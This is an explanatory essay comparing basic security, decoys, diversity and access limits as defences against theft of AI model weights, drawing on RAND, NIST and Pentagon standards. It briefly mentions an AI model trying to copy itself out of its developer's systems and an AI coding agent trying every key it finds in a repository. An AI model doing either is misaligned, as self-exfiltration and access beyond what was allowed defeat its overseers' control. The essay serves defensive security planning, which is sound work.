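# Should AI labs put decoys and system diversity ahead of basic security?

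## What is being compared, and how a theft of model weights unfolds

The companies that train the most capable AI models store each model as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without its owner's safeguards, so criminals, industrial spies and intelligence services all have reasons to want them. No developer has enough security staff to do everything that might keep such thieves out, so each has to set priorities. An engineer with a spare month could clear a backlog of software updates, plant fake files that raise an alarm when someone opens them, or reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights. Security specialists disagree about which of these should come first, especially when the thief works for a government.

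### Why a copied model cannot be recalled

Training a model is expensive, but running it is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with a finished model. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

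A company cannot cancel model weights on someone else's disk the way it can cancel a stolen password. Its usage monitoring and account bans affect only people who use the model through its own service. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It bases that count on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

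Weights have two properties that help the defender. They are large, running to terabytes for the biggest models, and they are stored in known places, so a developer can at least list the machines that hold them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is held in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation.

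### The measures

Basic security, often called security hygiene, has four parts.

Patching means installing the updates that fix known software flaws. At an AI company, this covers researchers' laptops as well as the servers that run the model. The laptops matter because a breach can start on an employee's computer. According to RAND, the breach of the password-manager company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out.

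Access control decides which people and programs may use which systems. An engineer who wants to edit the code that reads the weights might have to confirm the request with a physical security key, while a colleague in marketing cannot open that code. Logging records who did what, for example the account and time of every read of the weights. RAND recommends storing logs in a system that accepts new entries but allows no edits, so that an intruder cannot alter the record afterwards.

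Segmentation divides a network so that entry to one part does not give entry to the rest. An AI company might keep its office computers and its training machines on separate networks, with a narrow, guarded connection between them. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of an airliner, whose control systems and passenger entertainment system belong on different networks.

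A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake system, account or file that no one has a legitimate reason to touch. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee uses, with an alert if anyone opens the files. Almost any visit to a decoy therefore deserves attention, whereas a suspicious entry in ordinary logs sits among millions of innocent ones. RAND adds that honeypots are controversial and that many experts think they are ineffective. Ross and Pillitteri point out that the defender must isolate a decoy from real systems, or malicious code that lands on it may spread. A full decoy server therefore depends on working segmentation.

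A tripwire (also called a honeytoken or canary) is the easiest kind of decoy to set up, such as a planted credential or file that raises an alarm when used. An AI company could leave a cloud key that no program needs in a code repository and watch for anyone trying it. Ross and Pillitteri describe a version for databases, in which the owner adds some false email addresses. If mail ever arrives at one of them, someone has copied the database.

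Diversity means using different products or designs so that one flaw does not expose everything. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other, on every link between a developer's protected sites. If an intelligence service knows a flaw in one device, the other still encrypts the traffic.

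Randomization changes addresses, locations or configurations unpredictably, so that what an intruder has learned becomes outdated. Operating systems already do this on a small scale by varying where they place a program in memory. An AI company could go further and move the servers that answer customers' requests to new addresses at irregular times. Regularly rebuilding machines from a clean copy is a related practice, but it removes the intruder, whereas randomization only confuses them. Ross and Pillitteri note that rebuilding works even when the defender doesn't know whether anyone has broken in.

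The remaining family of measures limits access and copying. These go beyond access control, which checks whether a given person has permission. The developer reduces how many people, programs and connections can have permission, and may add an output limit, which caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

### One scale for attackers and one for defences

Whether any of this is worth doing depends on who the attacker is. RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce both scales unchanged in their 2026 report, and the table summarizes them.

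| Level | Attackers (OC) | Resources for one operation | A system at the matching SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Can likely stop them |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Can likely stop most of them |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups; insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have far less, but already have access) | Can likely stop them |
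| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as intercepted communications | Can likely stop most of these operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

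RAND deliberately weakened the wording at the bottom of the table, from "likely" to "could plausibly claim", because in 2024 it considered SL5 beyond anyone's reach. State intruders, well-funded teams that work for a government and pursue a target over months or years, belong in the last two rows. Security specialists call such teams advanced persistent threats, or APTs. Ross and Pillitteri define an APT by its behavior as much as its budget, saying that it returns to the same target repeatedly, tries to avoid notice and adapts when the defender resists.

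The budgets probably understate what states can do. As RAND observes, a government can reuse tools it has already built on the next target at very little cost. The most valuable of those tools exploit zero-days, flaws that have no patch because the people who could fix them don't know about them.

Reaching the higher security levels takes a large security staff. RAND's sample system at SL3 has a security team of 24 people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. At SL4 the team has about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level operations. At a developer with 2,000 employees, the 5 percent rule already gives a team of 100 at SL3, so the staffing difference at SL4 is the need for people with that experience, who are much harder to hire.

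RAND also assigns individual measures to levels, but this doesn't settle the order in which labs should adopt them. Update deadlines, access rules and logs appear at SL1 and SL2. Decoys first appear at SL3, together with a requirement for two independent layers, meaning barriers that do not fail for the same reason. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight, and diversity is one way to get them. RAND built the lists mainly by asking which attackers can carry out a given attack, then placing the countermeasure at the lowest level where that attack becomes realistic. It did not measure how much theft each hour of work prevents. The experts it consulted agreed more readily on what belongs in each level than on which measures contribute most to security, which is what a short-staffed security chief needs to know.

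Developers cite the scale in their safety policies, sometimes loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses one policy that promises protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for certain dangerous capabilities. According to a footnote, the policy follows RAND's goals and principles but leaves aside the concrete measures. Two companies could therefore both report SL2 and have quite different controls.

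### Four stages of a theft

A theft over the network has to pass through four stages, whoever carries it out.

The intruder first gains control of any machine or account that belongs to the developer or one of its suppliers. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about the theft of research secrets judged that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and employees who fall for a trick. A state intruder can use all of these and has zero-days in reserve.

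The intruder then has to spread through the network. The first machine they break into almost never holds the weights, and they do not yet know what does. They have to find out which systems and accounts matter and move between them without drawing attention, which can take a patient team months. This is also the stage when the defender knows the network better than the intruder does.

An attacker reaches the weights by taking control of a system that can read them. That may be the main store, a server that runs the model for customers, or a machine holding a forgotten copy that a researcher made for an experiment. RAND singles out such extra copies as a way the weights can be stolen even if the main store is thoroughly protected.

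Copying the weights out is the last stage, and the only one at which the size of the file slows the thief down. Over an unrestricted connection at ten gigabits per second, a terabyte takes only about 13 minutes to copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to lengthen covert copying from minutes and hours to days and years.

The measures act on these stages very unevenly.

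| Stage | Basic security | Decoys and tripwires | Diversity and randomization | Limits on access and copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Patching closes known flaws; access control blunts stolen passwords | Little effect | One flaw opens fewer machines | Little effect |
| Spreading | Segmentation confines the intruder; logs record movements | Alarm if the intruder tries a fake account, key or server | The intruder's map goes out of date | Little effect |
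| Reaching the weights | Access control guards the store; logs record each read | Alarm if the intruder opens a fake copy | A second barrier of a different make may hold | Few accounts and machines lead to the weights |
| Copying out | Logs can show a large transfer | Little effect, unless the thief also takes a marked file | Little effect | An output limit slows the copying |

A decoy can raise an alarm, but it doesn't block an intruder. The alarm is useful only if someone sees it, believes it and cuts the intruder off before the copying ends. An alarm that goes off while the intruder is still spreading through the network, which can take months, leaves plenty of time. One that goes off when the intruder is already reading the real weights leaves perhaps 13 minutes, unless something slows the transfer. A decoy's value therefore depends on measures in the other columns, and on whether anyone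 is on duty at night.

Patching and diversity do little to stop insiders. A dishonest employee with access to the weights skips the first two stages and may start at the third with a valid password. RAND does not include insiders among the threats SL2 should stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Thiergart and colleagues add a newer kind of insider, an AI model that tries to copy itself out, and expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against state attackers.

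Some thefts do not follow this sequence. Someone could carry off a disk, or query the public service in bulk and train an imitation on the answers. RAND lists 38 ways to attack weights, in nine categories, and warns that strong defenses against one category do not make up for a gap in another. For thefts that do cross the network, the table shows where the competing proposals differ.

### The three positions

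The first position is that decoys, randomization and diverse systems are worthwhile only once patching, access control, logging and segmentation are mature. NIST follows the same order. Its enhanced requirements, which Pillitteri and Ross (2026) issued in final form in May, build on a foundational standard.

Others argue that state intruders get past basic security anyway, so a developer facing them should start early on measures that expose or confuse someone who is already inside.

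The remaining position is that limits on access and copying should come before both, because anyone stealing the weights over the network has to reach them and then move them out, however the theft began.

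## The case for basic security first

People who put basic security first seldom dismiss decoys altogether, but they argue that decoys depend on it, because acting on an alarm requires controls that basic security provides. They also argue that diversity and randomization add more products and complexity for a team to manage when it may already be behind on its updates.

### What has to happen after an alarm

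A decoy is of limited use unless defenders can act on its alert. Suppose an AI company leaves a fake cloud key in a code repository, and someone tries it at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Somebody has to read the alert and work out which account and machine the attempt came from. If six engineers share one login, or the repository doesn't record who opened it, the responder learns only that someone is inside. The responder also needs the authority and tools to disable the account and disconnect the machine, and some idea of where else the intruder has been. If the intruder has stolen three accounts and the responder disables only one, the intruder still has access and now knows that the defenders are looking.

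A responder uses basic security at every step of handling an intrusion. Logs show which account the intruder is using, access control lets the responder shut it, and segmentation keeps the intruder in one part of the network in the meantime.

A security team that works 40 hours a week covers 24 percent of the week, and a patient intruder can wait until the team is off duty. An alarm at six on Friday evening would go unanswered for 63 hours, until the team came in at nine on Monday. In that time an unrestricted ten-gigabit-per-second connection could carry about 280 terabytes, many times the size of the largest models.

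A decoy stops an intrusion only if every step succeeds, so the chances multiply. In an invented example, an intruder has a 50 percent chance of touching a decoy, and the defenders have a 50 percent chance at each of three later steps: reading the alert in time, tracing the intruder and removing them completely. The decoy then stops about 6 percent of intrusions. Planting more decoys to raise the chance of touching one to 75 percent would increase that to about 9 percent. Keeping the same decoys and raising the chance of success at each later step to 90 percent would increase it to about 36 percent. Better response would also make alarms from ordinary logs more useful.

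The main weakness of this calculation is that it ignores how much work each measure takes. Building a round-the-clock response team could take a year, while one engineer might plant ten more fake keys in a morning, so the fake keys may still be worth adding first even though they bring a smaller gain.

Weak basic security can also make a decoy unreliable as an alarm. Honest people stay away from a decoy only where the company controls who can access which systems. At SL2, RAND lets researchers copy the weights to other servers for their own work, as long as the company applies its protections to those copies too. At such a company, a file on an obscure server that looks like the weights could easily be a colleague's working copy, and a curious researcher might open it. RAND stops allowing private copies at SL3, the same level at which it introduces a fake copy as a decoy.

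RAND also wants most employees to be unable to find out which honeypots are in use. If any engineer can browse every configuration file, the company can't hide them from its staff or from an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account.

### Extra machines and products need looking after

A decoy server takes more work to run than a planted key, which is just a line of text. The security team has to isolate the server, watch it, and rebuild it after each intrusion. False information also needs managing. In the 2021 edition of NIST's enhanced requirements, Ross and Pillitteri advise anyone who plants it to plan how to keep it away from authorized users. An AI company that left fake research notes for spies would have to make sure that a new employee didn't base an experiment on them.

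Diversity can also conflict with basic security, which mostly pushes toward uniformity. RAND asks even SL1 companies to use a single sign-on system, reasoning that each separate way of logging in gives attackers another target. It also advises companies at SL1 and SL2 to use standard security infrastructure unmodified. At that level of investment, it argues, home-made systems are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones.

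A company that runs two makes of firewall has to update both on time, train people on both and read two sets of logs. At SL2, RAND gives a company 7 days to install security updates on personal devices and 21 days on production systems. At SL3, the limits for critical updates fall to 2 and 7 days. If the company falls behind on the less familiar firewall, an intruder may get in through it. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". A second product can enlarge the attack surface, which is everything an intruder can reach and try to exploit, although the effect depends on how the two products are arranged.

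Ross and Pillitteri recommend diversity and randomization against state intruders, but they warn that diverse components can bring their own vulnerabilities and that smaller organizations may find diversity impractical. They add that moving systems around makes more work for the defenders as well as the intruder, so the organization has to update its management tools and retrain its staff.

The more widely a frontier developer diversifies its systems, the more it should worry about maintaining them. Ross and Pillitteri don't expect anyone to run several versions of everything, and suggest choosing a few critical components. The maintenance argument is strong against running two of every product across a company that is late with its updates, but much weaker against adding a second encryption device on a handful of links.

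### The order in the American standards

NIST has two tiers of security requirements for companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that needs protection but is not secret. The foundational tier is SP 800-171. The enhanced tier, SP 800-172, is for information that state intruders are likely to want. The September 2025 draft of the enhanced tier, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI*, assumes that a company has already satisfied SP 800-171.

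This order supports the dependence argument but does not suggest that basic security would stop a state attacker. In the 2021 edition, Ross and Pillitteri explain that they added the enhanced tier because NIST did not design the foundational tier to deal with advanced persistent threats.

The Pentagon built the two tiers into its certification program for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 has 15 requirements, Level 2 has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and Level 3, intended for the most sensitive work, adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172. A contractor must achieve Level 2 before it can seek Level 3, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026).

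The 24 requirements appear in a table in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). None of them calls for decoys, diversity or unpredictability. The Pentagon's choice is clearest in NIST's family of requirements on protecting systems and communications, where it took one of the five in the 2021 edition.

| NIST's enhanced requirement (2021) | In CMMC Level 3? | Drawback that NIST notes |
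|---|---|---|
| Diversity in chosen components | No | May bring new vulnerabilities; hard for small organizations |
| Unpredictable changes to systems | No | None |
| Means to confuse and mislead intruders | No | Authorized users may come across false information |
| Physical or logical isolation | Yes | The isolation technology may itself become a target |
| Moving functions and data between locations | No | More work for defenders |

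The Pentagon emphasized response instead. Level 3 requires a security operations center that works around the clock, though its staff may be remote or on call, and an incident team that can deploy within 24 hours. It also requires an automated inventory of system components, regular hunts for intruders who have evaded existing controls, and penetration tests (simulated attacks) at least once a year. A contractor that met these requirements could make good use of a decoy. A response within 24 hours would be fast enough if the decoy detected an intruder still exploring the network, but not if the intruder was already copying weights.

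The regulation gives no reason next to the table for leaving out the other requirements, and leaving them out does not mean they do not work. The table also lacks any requirement that two people approve the most sensitive operations, which NIST counts among the key elements of the enhanced tier and RAND requires at SL3. It also leaves out NIST's requirement to review storage regularly and delete unneeded sensitive information. Hardly anyone thinks that requirement is useless, since at an AI company it would mean deleting stray copies of the weights.

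The Pentagon may have left out the deception requirement because it is difficult to assess. Assessors check each requirement against a fixed set of statements, and the contractor has to satisfy every one that applies. NIST leaves blanks in many requirements for an agency to fill in, and the Pentagon could fill some of them with "within 24 hours" or "at least annually". In the deception requirement, the agency has to fill in the technique itself, and it is hard to write one answer that suits every contractor and that an assessor can mark as met or not met.

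The program has also drawn complaints for years about its cost to small firms, and in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its second phase, which was due to start on November 10. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the policy would drive many companies out of defense work, and puts the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion. The second phase would have introduced outside certification at Level 2, which covers only the foundational tier. During the suspension, the Pentagon is enforcing SP 800-171 through self-assessments and government-led evaluations. In late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

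The Pentagon also made its selection from a text that NIST has since replaced. Ross and Pillitteri's final revision superseded the February 2021 edition in May 2026, but on June 8 the regulation still incorporated the older edition by name. It also cited NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2022), a guide for assessors that NIST had withdrawn on May 13. According to Wiley, the Pentagon intends to go through further rulemaking before it adopts the new edition, which adds 80 requirements, withdraws 12 and significantly changes another 12. NIST describes the expanded areas in its release note as access control, segmentation, asset management and supply-chain security, so much of the growth in the enhanced tier is in stricter versions of basic security.

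The Pentagon's omission of decoys is weak evidence about what an AI developer should do. The Pentagon's program has to work for small contractors whose documents are scattered across ordinary office systems. A frontier developer has a large security budget and a few very large files in known places, so it can use measures that a small machine shop can't.

### RAND's advice and its exception

RAND's security levels for AI developers include decoys, which the Pentagon's list omits. SL3 calls for the measures in SP 800-171 and, once the Pentagon had finished defining them, those in CMMC Level 3, with honeypots as a separate addition. A developer that followed only the Pentagon's list would therefore fall short of SL3.

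SL3 also requires every control from SL1 and SL2. RAND recommends that a company have mature and effective controls at one level before it pays for the next, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. A company that spreads its staff over three levels at once may end up with half-working controls at all of them.

RAND based this advice on interviews with 32 experts, mostly practitioners, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, six security specialists from other parts of industry and six from national security agencies. They disagreed about a great deal, especially at the higher levels, but RAND reports "overwhelming agreement" on the importance of modern, well-implemented foundations, which many of them raised independently. The reasons it records are close to the dependence argument, namely that foundations let a security team control and monitor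 its systems, respond to incidents, and get more out of its other measures. RAND does not explain why some experts doubted honeypots, but the last of these reasons would also account for their doubts if they had seen alarms go off in companies that could not respond.

The same experts agreed just as strongly on confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data protected even while a program is using it. RAND places this measure at SL4 and did not consider it ready for production in 2024. So the experts were not saying that advanced measures should wait until the basics are perfect.

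RAND may also have put honeypots at SL3 for a simpler reason than that they depend on basic controls. In RAND's view, SL3 is the level at which a defender has to assume that attackers have unexpected access, perhaps because they are insiders or hold a zero-day. Decoys are meant to catch attackers who are already inside, so they are useful wherever a defender has to assume this. A company with SL2 controls that already attracts state intruders has to make that assumption before it reaches SL3.

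RAND allows one exception to its advice. A company that has to climb several levels in a short time, such as a few years, may need to start on the higher-level measures that it can't finish quickly while it is still completing the lower levels. Frontier developers have good reason to think this applies to them, because RAND also argues that if AI advances rapidly, adequate security will require companies to start investing immediately and to go well beyond what they were on course to do.

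The exception for slow measures helps the case for decoys less than it might seem to, because a planted key is one of the quickest things a security team can set up. RAND's examples of work that may take years are redesigning data centers, tightly limiting how people can access the weights, and building in redundant protections. Advocates of limits on access and copying can therefore use the exception more easily than advocates of decoys. Anyone who wants decoys early has to argue that they take too little work to delay the basics.

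### How much basic security a tripwire needs

The problem with the advice to wait until the basics are mature is that nobody ever finishes them. Vendors keep publishing updates, employees change jobs and keep permissions they no longer need, and researchers set up servers without telling the security team. RAND does not define "mature". If the word means "finished", a company that follows the advice will never plant a decoy.

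CMMC does have an endpoint of sorts. A contractor reaches Level 2 by meeting all 110 requirements, and one with a limited number of gaps can hold a conditional status for up to 180 days while it closes them. But passing only shows that the company met the requirements on the day of the assessment. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the program to rely less on such one-time assessments.

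A better way to set the order is to ask what each measure needs to work at all, and these needs differ a lot.

| Measure | What has to work first | How much basic security that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted key or password | An alert that reaches someone on call; a record of the account and machine involved; the power to shut off both | Some logging and access control |
| Fake copy of the weights | The same, plus a ban on private copies, so that honest staff have no reason to open it | Strict access control around the weights |
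| Decoy server | The same as for a planted key, plus isolation from real systems | Working segmentation |
| Second product for the same job | A list of where each product runs, and enough staff to update and watch both | Mature patching and logging |
| Moving addresses or locations | Tools and logs that keep track of machines as they move | Mature logging and system management |

At SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs, RAND already asks for most of what a planted key needs. An SL1 company gives each person their own account and device, logs access to the weights, and can quickly remove a compromised account or machine. Its security team may be a single person, and nobody has to be available to answer an alert outside working hours. SL2 requires a qualified team on call at all hours, which the company may hire from outside.

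Against a state intruder, it also helps if only a few people have the list of planted keys. The alert should travel by a route the intruder doesn't control, since someone who has taken over the company's chat system can delete a warning posted there.

The first row does not include complete patching. An unpatched laptop makes it easier for an intruder to get in, but the alarm still works when they try the key. So the dependence argument shows that a company should be able to respond to an alarm before it plants tripwires, but not that all of basic security has to come first. The argument mostly holds for decoy servers and widespread diversity, because they need segmentation or patching that already works.

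A company can find out whether it meets the minimum with a small test. A trusted employee uses one of the planted keys on a weekend night, without warning the people on call, and someone times how long the account stays open. If the account is closed in 20 minutes, planting more keys is useful. If it still works on Monday morning, the company should spend the next month improving its response.

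## The case for using decoys and diversity early

A company can pass that weekend test and still lose its weights, because basic security does not close every way in for a state intruder. People who favor decoys and diverse systems argue that a developer should spend some of its effort from the beginning on catching or confusing someone who is already inside.

### Why good basic security only delays a state intruder

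An intelligence service with a zero-day in a company's remote-access software can use it even when every machine is up to date. Access control lets in both a spy with a stolen login and an employee recruited by a foreign government. Segmentation has to leave open the connections people need for work, and an intruder who takes over the right engineer's account can use them. The logs record all this activity, but it may look like ordinary work.

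Each of these measures still slows an intruder down. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) cites a study in which multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a phone or a security key, cut the risk of compromise by more than 99 percent, even for users whose passwords had leaked. Intruders can get around it by tricking a user into approving a login or taking over a session after the user has logged in. A criminal can try another company instead, but a state team that wants one particular model has to keep trying, and may have a year to do it.

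RAND's 2024 report on model weights supports the claim that states are a different kind of problem. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues found that eight of their 38 attacks are probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. They also judged that off-the-shelf tools cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. The experts they interviewed almost all supported good foundations but disagreed about what a company should do above SL3, so their agreement doesn't settle what a company should add once states are its main worry.

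These findings are better evidence that basic security is insufficient than that adding decoys would make it sufficient. Most commercial decoys are off-the-shelf tools too. Decoys work best against an intruder who has broken into an ordinary machine and has to explore the network. A thief who tampers with a server before it reaches the data center, or recruits an engineer who can already read the weights, has little need to explore and may never come across a fake key.

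Another reason to plant decoys early is that intruders may already be inside. If an intruder got in last month and planted a way to return, this month's patches will not remove them, but a fake key planted now can still catch them. A company that finishes its basic security before planting any decoys is assuming that nobody is inside in the meantime.

The argument is stronger for a company that already does the basics reasonably well. RAND wrote in its 2026 report on research secrets that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices that match the measures at the lower levels. If so, those companies are choosing between improving existing controls and adding a new kind.

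### What NIST recommends against an intruder who is already inside

In NIST's enhanced requirements, Ross and Pillitteri also start from the premise that a state intruder "may find ways to compromise established defenses despite the best safeguards". When that happens, they want the organization to have other ways to detect, mislead and slow the intruder. Seven of their requirements cover decoys, diversity and randomization. The examples in the last column are invented.

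| Requirement | What it asks for | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Components that exist to attract attacks, so that defenders can detect, deflect and study them | A fake training server on an isolated network |
| Concealment and Misdirection | Techniques that mislead intruders | Making the weight store look like an old backup server |
| Tainting | Hidden data or functions that reveal when someone has taken information out | A document that contacts the company when someone opens it elsewhere |
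| Randomness | Unpredictability in operations and equipment | Searching for intruders at irregular times |
| Heterogeneity | Different technologies for chosen components | Two operating systems among the machines that guard the weights |
| Supplier Diversity | Safeguards from different suppliers at chosen places | Firewalls from two companies, one behind the other |
| Change Processing and Storage Locations | Moving data or computing work, on a schedule or at random | Moving the weights to a different server every few weeks |

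All seven names appear in the September 2025 draft. They are unchanged in the final text of May 2026, as reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, a catalog that matches security standards with one another.

According to the draft, moving things around can also expose an intruder. If a lab moves its model weights, the intruder has to search again, and each search is another chance to make a mistake that gives them away. Ross and Pillitteri also expect uncertainty to make some intruders hesitate.

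Diversity makes an attack harder in a different way. An intruder with a zero-day for one firewall needs another zero-day for a second, different firewall. The draft describes intruders having to use techniques they were saving for more valuable targets. This could matter even to a rich state, because every use of a zero-day risks exposing it. Once the supplier issues a fix, the flaw starts to become less useful against every other target.

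Another of the draft's ideas is to add a large amount of valid but useless information to a data store, so that a thief has to copy and analyze more. Suppose an AI company put nine convincing fakes beside a one-terabyte set of weights. A thief who couldn't tell them apart would need about two hours and 13 minutes to copy all ten over an unrestricted ten-gigabit connection, up from about 13 minutes for the real file alone. This fails if the thief can see which file the company's servers load, and an intruder who controls one of those servers probably can.

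NIST's advice counts against spending every hour on keeping intruders out. Ross and Pillitteri sort their enhanced requirements by whether they make a system hard to penetrate, detect intruders and limit the damage, or keep the organization working during an attack. They recommend a balance, and warn that choosing requirements from only one group could produce an unbalanced response to state intruders. But they wrote this for organizations that have already met the foundational tier of requirements, and their final text does not expect agencies to select every enhanced one. Their advice therefore supports using decoys against states, but not the claim that decoys should come before basic security.

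### Why a decoy raises fewer false alarms

Companies have far more honest logins than intruders, so even an accurate detector can overwhelm staff with false alarms. Suppose a company records a million sessions, each a login and the work that follows, and one belongs to an intruder. A program that looks for unusual behavior catches 99 percent of intruder sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest ones. Since 0.1 percent of a million is 1,000, the company gets about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

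Now suppose the company plants a decoy that the intruder touches half the time and that one honest session in a million touches by accident. On average, two million sessions then produce two false alarms and one real one. An alarm from the decoy therefore has a one in three chance of being real, compared with about one in 1,000 for an alarm from the detector.

A company with 5,000 accounts, each starting ten sessions a day, would reach a million sessions in 20 days. The detector would raise about 50 false alarms a day, which would take more than 12 hours to check at 15 minutes each. The decoy would raise about one false alarm in the whole 20 days, so the staff could treat every decoy alarm as an emergency.

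All of these numbers are invented, and some of them matter much more than others.

| Alarm | Intruder sessions that set it off | Honest sessions that set it off | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Decoy | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Decoy that intruders usually avoid | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Decoy that honest people sometimes find | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
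| Decoy in plain view | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |

The decoy's advantage depends mostly on how rarely honest people touch it. If about one honest session in 2,000 did so, the decoy would be no better than the detector. The company's own software can also cause false alarms. Many companies run programs that search their code for keys left there by mistake, and a program that tests the keys it finds will set off the alarm. An AI coding agent that tries every key in a repository to get a job working could do the same.

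Decoy passwords, or honeywords, show how decoys can cause false alarms. The company stores several fake passwords alongside each user's real one, so a thief who steals the list is likely to try a fake. But a user who mistypes a password may also enter a fake that resembles it. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* concedes that false alarms may be somewhat more common with honeywords than with mature anomaly detection. A false-alarm rate like one in a million is plausible only for a decoy that honest people and programs have no reason to access.

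The intruder's chance of touching the decoy has less effect on the number of false alarms, but it determines how many intruders the company misses. Even at the original 50 percent, the decoy misses half of intruders. The detector misses only 1 percent, provided that someone can pick out its real alarms from the false ones. A decoy is therefore a poor replacement for ordinary monitoring, though it can be a very good addition.

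Counting only one intruder session also understates how well the detector would do against a patient intruder. Someone who stayed for months might account for 100 of the million sessions. The detector would flag 99 of those, giving about ten false alarms for each real one, and an analyst might notice the same account appearing repeatedly. The decoy would still do better even if the intruder touched it only once in the 100 sessions, with one false alarm for each real one, but its advantage would shrink from a factor of about 500 to about ten.

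But 99 percent is a generous detection rate against a state intruder who uses a real employee's account and keeps to that employee's habits. If the detector caught 10 percent of single sessions, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* cites industry data suggesting that monitoring often catches attacks late. In that data, 46 percent of organizations detected attacks only after the intruder had taken over the targeted accounts, and another 27 percent detected them even later.

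### Whether a skilled intruder would spot the decoy

One objection is that a state intruder knows about decoys and will look out for them. Badly made ones are easy to recognize. *PHANTOM* (2026), which describes a system for tailoring fake credentials to the organization that plants them, gives the example of an Amazon cloud key with a standard region and a generic user name. Its format is valid, but it lacks the traces of the company's own projects and naming habits that real keys tend to carry.

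Tailored decoy credentials are harder to detect than ones made from templates. When the researchers ran three models of scanning software over both kinds, the scanners flagged 13 percent of the tailored credentials and 39.1 percent of the template ones. If an intruder who would otherwise have touched a decoy half the time avoided every one that such a scanner flagged, the chance of a touch would fall to about 44 percent with tailored credentials and 30 percent with template ones. In the earlier calculation, false alarms for each real one would rise from 2 to 2.3 with tailored credentials and 3.3 with template ones. The company would miss more intruders, but its alarms would be almost as trustworthy as before.

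These scanners are a weak stand-in for a state team, which may have spent months reading the company's code and so have many real keys to compare with the decoys. It can also buy the same commercial decoys as the company and learn what they look like. The experiments with human attackers, covered in a later section, are a better guide to how much this matters.

Even an intruder who knows that a company uses decoys has to check each key before trying it, and will sometimes leave a real key alone because it looks odd. Checking takes time and leaves traces in the logs. Ross and Pillitteri's description of a hesitating intruder fits this case reasonably well, although the delay matters less to a team with a year to spend.

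Some planted credentials also work after the intruder has left. *PHANTOM* points out that a stolen fake key can raise an alarm when the thief tries it, and reveal which machines the thief is using, even if the company never noticed the break-in. At an AI company, this helps if the intruder copied a code repository in March and tried its keys in April while still looking for a way to the weights, but the alarm comes too late if they had already copied the weights.

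The more serious danger is false reassurance. An intruder who recognizes a decoy will avoid it, so the company gets no alert, just as if nobody had broken in. If the security chief takes six months without an alert as proof that the network is clean, and cuts back on searching for intruders, the decoys have made the company less safe.

### Cheap tripwires and costly diversity

The case for acting early is much stronger for tripwires than for the rest of the list. Planting a few dozen fake keys takes so little work that the company loses almost nothing if they prove useless. Replacing the keys as the company's naming habits change, and exempting the security team's own scanners, takes a few hours a month.

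Diversity costs more because the company must maintain every extra product, and a lapse in maintenance could let in an ordinary criminal. The 2025 draft suggests virtualization, in which software imitates a separate computer, as a cheaper substitute. A company can use it to disguise its systems without paying for several real platforms, or to change operating systems often with less work. But if every machine beneath the disguise shares the same flaw, an intruder who sees through it can still exploit that flaw on all of them.

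Randomization falls between tripwires and diversity in how much work it takes. Searching for intruders on Tuesday night one week and Saturday morning the next takes almost no extra effort. Moving the servers that hold the weights takes far more, and every move could leave a forgotten copy behind. Varying search times therefore belongs with tripwires, and moving servers with diversity.

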